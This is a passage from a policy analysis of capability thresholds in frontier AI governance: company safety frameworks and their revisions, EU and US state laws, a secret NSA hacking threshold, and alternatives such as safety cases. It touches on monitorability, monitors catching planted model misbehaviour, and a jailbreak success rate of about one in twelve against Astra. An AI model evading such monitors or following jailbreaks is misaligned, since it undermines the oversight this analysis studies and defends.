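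A model with a time horizon 33,000 times as long wouldn't be 33,000 times as dangerous, and the same progress looks much smaller on other scales. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 70 points in five years. That is roughly eight times the gap of about nine points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so a five-year-old threshold would be far out of date on that scale too.

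To keep reviews less than one doubling apart, a company would have to hold them more often than every four months. Anthropic comes close to this pace with its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and in which it must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds. It promises continual updates in its policy, but sets no date for reviewing whether the thresholds are still in the right place.

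### Keeping a limit current

An early warning threshold is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. With effective compute growing about 35-fold a year, Anthropic's models would have used up the sixfold buffer in its 2023 policy in about six months (12 × ln 6 / ln 35), which isn't long to build new safeguards. The buffer was also hard to apply. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to show whether a model was a factor of six below the threshold.

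Repeated tests can start after a set amount of growth or a set time. Anthropic's first policy used both. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months because people can improve a finished model with better prompting and tools. If a model's effective compute was a factor of six below the danger level, it could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below. But short intervals can rush teams and make their tests worse. Anthropic's review found that one round had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company extended the interval from three months to six.

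An expiry date forces somebody to make a decision. The EU approves the active ingredients of weedkillers for a limited period, after which farmers have to stop using them unless regulators renew the approval. The approval for glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, but the scientific review was late, so the European Commission extended it by a year. Regulators will be tempted to do the same whenever a deadline becomes awkward. An AI standard would also need to put the expiry date on the permission to release models, so that the company had to justify its threshold again before the permission was renewed. If the threshold itself expired, the company could simply wait until the limit no longer applied.

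A company that defines higher tiers in advance knows what it has to build next. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's policy used to cover safeguards for two levels beyond its current models and now covers only one. They add that the company never clearly defined its standards for the higher levels, so it gave up less than it seemed to. A company can easily name a tier long before it knows what safeguards it should require, as OpenAI did when it created its Critical tier and left most of them for later.

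Lawmakers can also let an agency change a threshold without a new law. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations if, for example, algorithms improve. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The weakness is that the Commission can also raise the threshold, and a company that wants it raised has fewer people to persuade than if the change required a new law.

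### Abilities that nobody has listed

All these tools work best when someone has already named the ability to watch for. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) argues that naming it is getting harder because AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. In 2016, organisers offered a prize for a program that could resolve simple ambiguities with 90 per cent accuracy, such as whether "it" refers to a trophy or to the suitcase that the trophy won't fit into. The best entries barely beat guessing, but by 2019 programs had reached 90 per cent. Karnofsky concludes that AI may soon be able to do almost anything a person can, creating many possible risks that nobody can observe yet. He also thinks that waiting until researchers understand those risks well could mean waiting too long.

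Most of Pachocki's examples are abilities that people had already named but expected to appear later. A company can catch these by testing often against a list, but the list won't include abilities that nobody has thought of, and Pachocki expects some of those from the next generation of models.

Environmental law mostly regulates dangers by listing them, as EPA does with ninety or so drinking-water contaminants. With a list, everyone knows exactly what to test for, but adding new dangers can take a very long time. Manufacturers have used PFAS, the "forever chemicals", since the 1940s, but EPA set its first drinking-water limits on any of them only in 2024. To find contaminants missing from the list, EPA makes water systems test for up to 30 unregulated ones every five years, which is how it learned how widespread some PFAS were.

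General measures don't depend on a list of known dangers. For example, regulators can test a factory's waste water by putting minnows and water fleas in it for a few days and counting how many die. This test can detect a poison that nobody has listed, or chemicals that are harmful only when mixed. It doesn't identify the poison, and it misses anything that harms people but not the animals. Log-perplexity and the Epoch index are general measures of AI, but they are less informative than this test because they show only that a model has become more capable, not whether it has become harmful.

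A catch-all duty makes the company responsible for finding the danger. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that handles extremely hazardous substances must work out how an accident could happen and prevent it, whether or not EPA has listed the substance. An AI law could similarly forbid a developer to release a model that it knew, or should have found out, posed a severe danger of any kind. Such a duty never goes out of date, but the developer can't be sure beforehand how much searching is enough. Courts usually settle that after an accident, which would be too late for the worst AI risks.

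The three would work better together. For example, a standard could require a developer to run an open-ended search whenever its best model had gained five points on the Epoch index since the last search. Skilled people would spend a fixed number of days exploring the model without a list of dangers, and the developer would write thresholds for any dangers they found. The catch-all duty would cover dangers that they should have found but didn't.

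### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed another way to limit abilities that nobody can list. A News reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, co-wrote the statement. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. It argues that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

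The limits could change as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. OpenAI would measure progress by log-perplexity and other evaluations.

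Monitorability is a sensible first condition because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangers. Someone who can follow a model's reasoning may notice it doing something that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI also explains why it wants all developers to share the same limits. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

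The statement leaves most of the standard undefined. It contains no numbers and doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. "How smart" could refer to one model or to a million copies working together, and "people" could mean an average adult, the best specialist in each field or a whole research institute. It also doesn't specify how good monitoring must be. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of planted misbehaviour might be good enough for a model that answers customers' questions but far too weak for one that runs a company's research.

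Log-perplexity is an odd choice for a threshold defined relative to human performance, because people are bad at predicting the next token and small language models surpassed them at it years ago. Log-perplexity can be used to rank models against one another, but not to measure how far a model exceeds people at anything else.

Letting the limit rise with human abilities also causes problems if those abilities include what people can do with AI. Suppose each new model may be at most 1.5 times as capable, on some agreed scale, as people using the previous one. If those people perform about as well as the model they use, the limit could rise about 58-fold over ten generations, even if nobody became more capable without AI.

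OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting such standards will take judgement, and says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A company is right not to decide that alone, but the limit can't take effect until someone decides.

### Changes since 2023

Companies have already changed many of their thresholds and the rules around them. These are the main changes outside AI research:

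| Date | Change | Stated reason | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3 and makes it a checkpoint for more tests | The level it had chosen didn't justify ASL-3 | The change log gives no evidence for this |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | It lasted less than a year; version 3.4 refers to well-funded teams instead |
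| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion and moves nuclear and radiological weapons to research without thresholds | Other rules cover persuasion; tracked risks must meet five criteria | It doesn't explain which criteria the research categories fail |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Misuse is more likely through a jailbreak than through theft by staff | It came eight days before the first model that needed ASL-3 |
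| August 2025 | xAI leaves its draft cyber thresholds out of its final framework | None | Its newest model had exceeded them a month earlier |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Its research on how AI manipulates people | The threshold refers to expected harm, which testers can't observe |
| February 2026 | Anthropic adds sabotage, and removes radiological and nuclear weapons and its references to hacking | None for the removals | Williams and Freund point out the missing explanation |
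| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its threshold for novel weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" | The log doesn't say whether the new wording is stricter |

Anthropic appears so often here partly because it keeps a public log of its changes and usually explains them. A company that replaced its policy without logging the change would look more consistent than it was.

A company that revises a threshold because of better evidence should be able to say what it has learned since it wrote the old one. It also helps to know whether one of its models was about to cross the threshold. xAI's change looks worst on both counts, because the company gave no reason and removed the thresholds just after they had started to matter.

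Anthropic's change on self-replication is easier to defend, because the company had chosen the level as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats. A company should revise its standard as it learns more, although outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the change.

Anthropic's change on insiders is harder to judge. The company argued that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that only a few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but the company could have made the same argument when it rewrote the policy seven months earlier. Claude Opus 4 was about to come out, so convenience probably played some part.

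Anthropic had both motives for lengthening its test interval. If the only problem had been missing the deadline by three days, a one-week grace period would have solved it. The company's better argument was that testing every three months made its teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. That is a real finding, although the longer interval also made the company's work easier.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for the removals of February 2026. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think those risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and they note that hacking had never been a formal category in the policy. But Anthropic dropped even the reference to hacking in a year when its models became very good at it, and it should have published any evidence it had that this was safe.

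OpenAI's changes of April 2025 depended more on what the company thought a framework was for than on new evidence. The company published its five criteria, so readers can examine them and may reasonably disagree with them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has always been able to revise the policy, though readers could easily think it was more binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is right to keep revising, because current frameworks won't remain adequate. They are more concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's revisions as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

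### Rules for making changes

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. Outsiders can therefore see what has changed, but they may get no advance notice and have no formal say. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

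Anthropic has a better rule for the goals in its safety roadmap, which it says it will try not to make less ambitious simply because it can't reach them. The company could apply the same rule to its thresholds, and would then have to give another reason for loosening any of them.

Advance notice of changes would help too, but EPA's procedure would be too slow for AI. The agency took more than a year to finalize its proposed 9.0 limit, and a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Delay is most harmful when a limit needs tightening, so a company could be allowed to tighten a threshold immediately but required to publish any proposal to loosen one 60 days in advance, with its evidence, and answer the main objections. If even 30 days' notice had been required in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old security requirement, delay it,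 or say publicly that it wanted an exception.

Under US drinking-water law, when EPA revises a limit, the new one must protect people's health at least as well as the old one. A similar rule for AI thresholds would keep them from gradually weakening, but it would also have forced Anthropic to keep a self-replication threshold that it thought was wrong. Companies that could never correct an overly strict threshold would probably write vaguer ones.

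A rule could instead let a company loosen a threshold only for models it has not yet trained. The company would judge any model it had already trained by both the old and new versions, publish both results, and apply whichever duties are stricter. It would then gain much less by changing a threshold just before a release, and a real correction would still benefit its later models. Under this rule, xAI would have had to report that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds xAI was removing.

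Small changes to a threshold can add up to a large one. If a company raised a numerical threshold by 10 per cent every six months, each change might seem trivial, but after three years the threshold would be 77 per cent higher. An outside reviewer could guard against this by comparing each new version with the one from three years earlier as well as with the previous one.

These rules depend on telling a looser threshold from a stricter one, which isn't always easy. When Anthropic replaced its state-programme threshold with one about well-funded teams, it changed both the attackers and the kind of help that counted. A company could also call almost any change a clarification. The reviewer could decide such cases, and treat a change as a loosening when in doubt. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its Risk Reports, but judging threshold changes would be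 much easier, because the reviewer would mostly need to compare two versions of a policy and check how the company's latest models would fare under each.

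## Making thresholds binding

A company that sets its own threshold can change it, and an outside reviewer who disagrees can only object publicly. A threshold starts to bind a company when someone else has power over where it is set, whether a model has crossed it, or what happens after a model crosses it. Different people can hold these powers.

Drink-driving law gives the jobs of setting the limit, testing for it and enforcing it to different bodies. In most US states, the legislature has set the limit at 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood, the police test drivers with a calibrated machine, and the state takes away the licences of those over the limit. Under most company policies on frontier AI, the developer sets its own threshold, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results, so the threshold does little to constrain it. Governments have begun to take over some of these jobs,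 but they rarely set the threshold.

| Regime | Who sets the threshold | Who decides that a model has crossed it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | The company | The company | Whatever the policy promises, until the company changes it |
| EU AI Act | The Act sets a compute threshold; companies set their own capability tiers | The company first, but the European Commission can disagree | Duties to test and reduce risk, with fines; the Commission can order a model off the market |
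| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | The company must follow its own framework or face fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | The company | The same, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably the company | Probably the company | Duties under state law |
| Executive Order 14409 (hacking only) | The director of the National Security Agency, in secret | The same director | The developer may offer the government early access |
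| Order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Nobody published one | The federal government | A shutdown of nineteen days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody | Companies and the auditors they hire | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The company | The company, checked by licensed auditors | Fines |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The policy now has a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and a short appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do.

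The main promises concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
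| At least one competitor is close and can't make that argument | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix. It covers the case that the other two rows leave out. In any situation, Anthropic also promises to try hard to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and would cost Anthropic about the same, but the company won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises began to matter in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold because of models it expected to build. OpenAI is so close behind or ahead that Anthropic can hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also can't easily show that every competitor has its risks contained, since companies keep their newest models private. The last row therefore probably applies. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell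 which situation it is in, and a company that can't tell has no duty to wait.

The obvious criticism of the change is that a pledge to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before that point. Anthropic itself says that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, had not arisen. Under the old commitment, the November declaration would have left Anthropic facing the hard question of whether its safeguards were adequate, and it would have had to pause if they were not, whereas now it only has to report how it is doing.

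Some evidence supports Anthropic's defence. OpenAI paused in September and says this put it at a real disadvantage. Anthropic also says in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it has since delayed a training run without being obliged to. But it chose how long to delay, whereas its old pledge would have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready.

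OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did, but each needs strong evidence about the others before it acts. None of them stops, although all are willing. An outside body that could inspect all three and report to each would solve this without forcing any company to act against its will. Companies that make their restraint depend on their rivals' have in effect said that they could accept a common limit, which is a good argument for a government to set one.

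### Laws that hold companies to their own thresholds

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No test measures these capabilities directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, even though compute is a weak guide to danger. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold for these duties, based on criteria such as benchmark results or number of business users.

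The definition is a kind of capability threshold, but it depends on how capable a model is relative to others rather than on how dangerous it is. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be just as dangerous in 2029 as today, but by then it might be far behind the most advanced models.

Companies choose the capability levels at which their safeguards change. Those that signed the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers, but they choose where to put them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore reject a company's assessment of its own model,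 which no American state can do under the laws described below.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework that includes thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set the thresholds, but it requires each developer to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

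SB 53's duty to justify changes may not apply to Anthropic's main policy, the document that most people read, because the company handles the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the main policy in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, without explaining why.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge the model as well as the paperwork. The governor negotiated the removal of that ban. Illinois' SB 315 is similar and probably also lets the developer set the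 level.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. The maximum in California is about $1 million, which the company takes in every ten minutes or so. The fine alone wouldn't make any company hold back a model, though a lawsuit would also take up its time and damage its reputation.

Laws of this kind also give companies a reason to write vague thresholds. Suppose one company promises safeguards once a model completes a given attack in 30 per cent of attempts, and another promises them once a model gives attackers "meaningful" help. If each releases, without safeguards, a model that succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, the attorney general can prove the first company's violation from its own test results, but the second company can argue that the help its model gives is not "meaningful". A legislature could weaken this incentive by requiring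 every threshold to specify a test and the score that triggers safeguards, even if it let each company choose the score.

### A secret threshold and a shutdown without one

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination.

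The order thus gives the US government the power to set a capability threshold, which none of the laws above does. But crossing the threshold creates no duty for developers. They may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order says it authorises no mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one earlier draft allowed 90 days and another would have made the review compulsory.

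Officials finished the framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as de facto licensing. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a secret test keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders can't check how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently, because the order requires no unclassified report to Congress. Even some of the people who build the models may lack the clearance to learn the threshold.

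The director of the NSA also holds two of the three powers at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model qualifies. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the government.

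According to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), the review also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large gap because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers if a danger emerges later, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. Open-weight models should therefore have priority for review before release.

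A voluntary review can still be hard to refuse. In June, the same month as the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, for nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that customers lost a critical supplier without warning, and that there were no published criteria and no defined way for the company to get its models reinstated. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a limited group two weeks before everyone else. De Mooy thinks companies cooperate because they expect resisting to hurt them more than complying.

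The shutdown was by far the most consequential government action in the table, yet it had no public threshold. Officials may have had good evidence of danger, but other developers couldn't tell from the order whether their own models would be next, so they had no way to stay within the limit. Unexplained orders also invite suspicion about motives. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk a few months earlier, and the company was suing over it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government's role in choosing who gets early access could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

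In late September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits, which keeps the country on a path of self-regulation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see who has failed, but the published milestones don't include a capability threshold. An auditor can check that a company monitors its models without learning how capable a model has to be before the company must hold it back.

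The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its vice chair, Emil Michael, promised in early November to publish all the laws that already apply to the companies. He argues that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" could write a law that kills the industry (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

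### Bills in Congress

The most developed bill began in June as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

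The draft defined the harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. It did not set the capability level at which a model could do such harm. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the companies' plans would have to identify those thresholds.

In July the lawmakers moved these provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill's duties would depend on what a system can do, but *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), which relies on the lawmakers' summary, says they would vary with the size of the developer. The summary is probably more reliable.

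Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, praises the bill for not freezing one testing method into law. Licensed auditors would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any auditor whose work proved unreliable. This would help with tests that go out of date in months. But if companies choose their own auditors, an auditor can also win business by being lenient. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

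The bill would also override state laws on how companies build models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That may change, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, the danger behind Anthropic's research threshold. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own, so any of these changes would need the president's signature or many Republican votes.

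### Regulating the company

Some people would rather regulate companies than models, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank instead of approving each loan. A model's danger depends heavily on how its developer guards the weights, monitors its staff and uses unreleased models in its own research. An attacker can also combine several models that each stay below their thresholds. An examiner who knows the company well might notice these risks, which a test of one model would miss. A threshold based on company size is also easy to check, because accountants already audit revenue, and it spares small firms.

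However, a revenue threshold can exclude companies that it should cover. A new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product has almost no revenue but could still train a frontier model. A rule based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but not a small firm that improved somebody else's open-weight model.

Bank supervision also uses thresholds. US law generally requires regulators to take over a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity, roughly what its owners have at stake, falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Congress added that rule in 1991, after supervisors who relied on their own judgement had let failing savings banks stay open for years. An AI supervisor with wide discretion and no fixed threshold might be just as reluctant to stop a popular product.

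### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

For AI, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model. The developer could argue that the model can't cause a given harm, or that it could but the safeguards would stop it. The regulator wouldn't have to list every dangerous ability in advance, and the developer could revise the argument as models change. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already take this form.

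The developer also writes the safety case, and can write it to reach the answer it wants. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a new model if its earlier models did no visible harm.

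A safety case therefore needs an assessor who understands the subject and can reject the case. Developers should only have to write one above some threshold, or the requirement would cover every student who trains a small model. That threshold could be set low, because crossing it would only start an examination.

### Requiring the best safeguards in use

US water pollution law offers a way to regulate without knowing how much harm a given level of pollution does. Before 1972, states set standards for the quality of a river and had to work out which factory had caused a breach. They rarely could when twenty factories shared a river. The Clean Water Act made EPA base limits instead on what the best treatment technology in an industry could achieve at an affordable cost. Every plant in that industry has to meet the limit, however clean or dirty its river is, but it may use any equipment to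 do so.

An AI regulator could do the same with safeguards. It would identify the developer with the most robust filters against weapons questions, or the best protection for its weights, and require the others to match it. Nobody would have to estimate the number of terrorists or agree on an acceptable risk of a pandemic. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards is a voluntary version of this.

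Requiring the best safeguard in use is the easiest of the alternatives to start with, but that safeguard may not be good enough. In OpenAI's own tests, about one in twelve attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyber attacks still succeeded. The Clean Water Act deals with inadequate technology by requiring a plant to meet a stricter limit if the river would otherwise stay too dirty. The equivalent for AI would have to be a capability threshold above which even the best current safeguards don't suffice, so the hard question of where to set a threshold would remain for the most dangerous models.

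The rules can also become outdated. The EPA's 1982 limits for wastewater from steam power plants stayed in place until 2015. And if every improvement becomes compulsory, a company has a reason not to show that an expensive safeguard works.

### Whether a binding capability limit exists yet

In the most important sense, no binding capability limit exists, because no public law specifies a level of a particular ability and imposes duties on every developer whose model reaches it. In California, however, a company's own capability threshold is enforceable for as long as the company keeps it.

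The order against Anthropic is harder to classify because it was a decision about one company rather than a limit that a developer could know about beforehand and stay under. It did bind the company completely, and officials presumably issued it because of what the models could do.

Governments set binding numerical limits when they can count what they are limiting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres abroad that serve Chinese and certain other foreign companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that would give those companies more than 12 million units of computing power, the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule takes effect on publication, and the public then has 60 days to comment. An agency can therefore set a limit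 quickly when it has the legal authority and a measure that inspectors can check on an invoice.

### What a regulator would need

A regulator that wanted to set a binding capability limit could begin with hacking, where tests are furthest advanced. It would need a law that lets it set the limit, examine models and stop a release, because a president can't create a new licensing system by executive order alone.

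A binding threshold would have to have a published level. De Mooy points out that export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, publishing key lengths while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI rule could specify the kind of network, its defences and the share of attempts that must succeed, while the test networks stay private so that nobody could train a model on them.

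The regulator would also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, enough computing power to run long tests, and access before the developer starts using the model widely inside the company. Its staff would need to be able to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test was run badly. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI standards centre $300 million over about three years. That would have paid for many hacking tests, but the centre would have had to compete with AI companies for the people to run them.

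The regulator would have little time for testing. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it grows by nearly a fifth during a 30-day review and by about two thirds during a 90-day one. A month is long enough to run 60 attempts at a network attack but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices, which took almost three months of sessions in 2025. The regulator would therefore have to run such trials continuously on earlier models and judge how much better the new one was. Amodei's proposed wait before companies use a new model in their own research would give testers some of the time they need.

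Somebody has to decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes and the evidence is still unclear. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons, which protects companies from officials who stall. Under US drug law, by contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it. A sensible compromise would depend on whether the release can be reversed. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the release could go ahead under monitoring, but an open-weight release would have to wait for a decision.

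De Mooy also asks for a short list of possible outcomes, from free release to restriction, with written reasons for each and an appeal to a different authority. These rights would take up the regulator's scarce time, but they would also make its limits more likely to survive in court. Companies would find it easier to accept an unwelcome decision if they had seen the same rule applied to their rivals.

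Foreign developers would be the hardest to cover. A US regulator can stop American companies from offering a Chinese open-weight model to their customers, but it can't stop the developer from posting the model on a foreign website or an attacker from downloading it. American companies would then cite marginal risk to argue that a limit on them alone protects nobody. That argument would be wrong as long as the most capable models were American, but partly right whenever an equally capable foreign model was already available.
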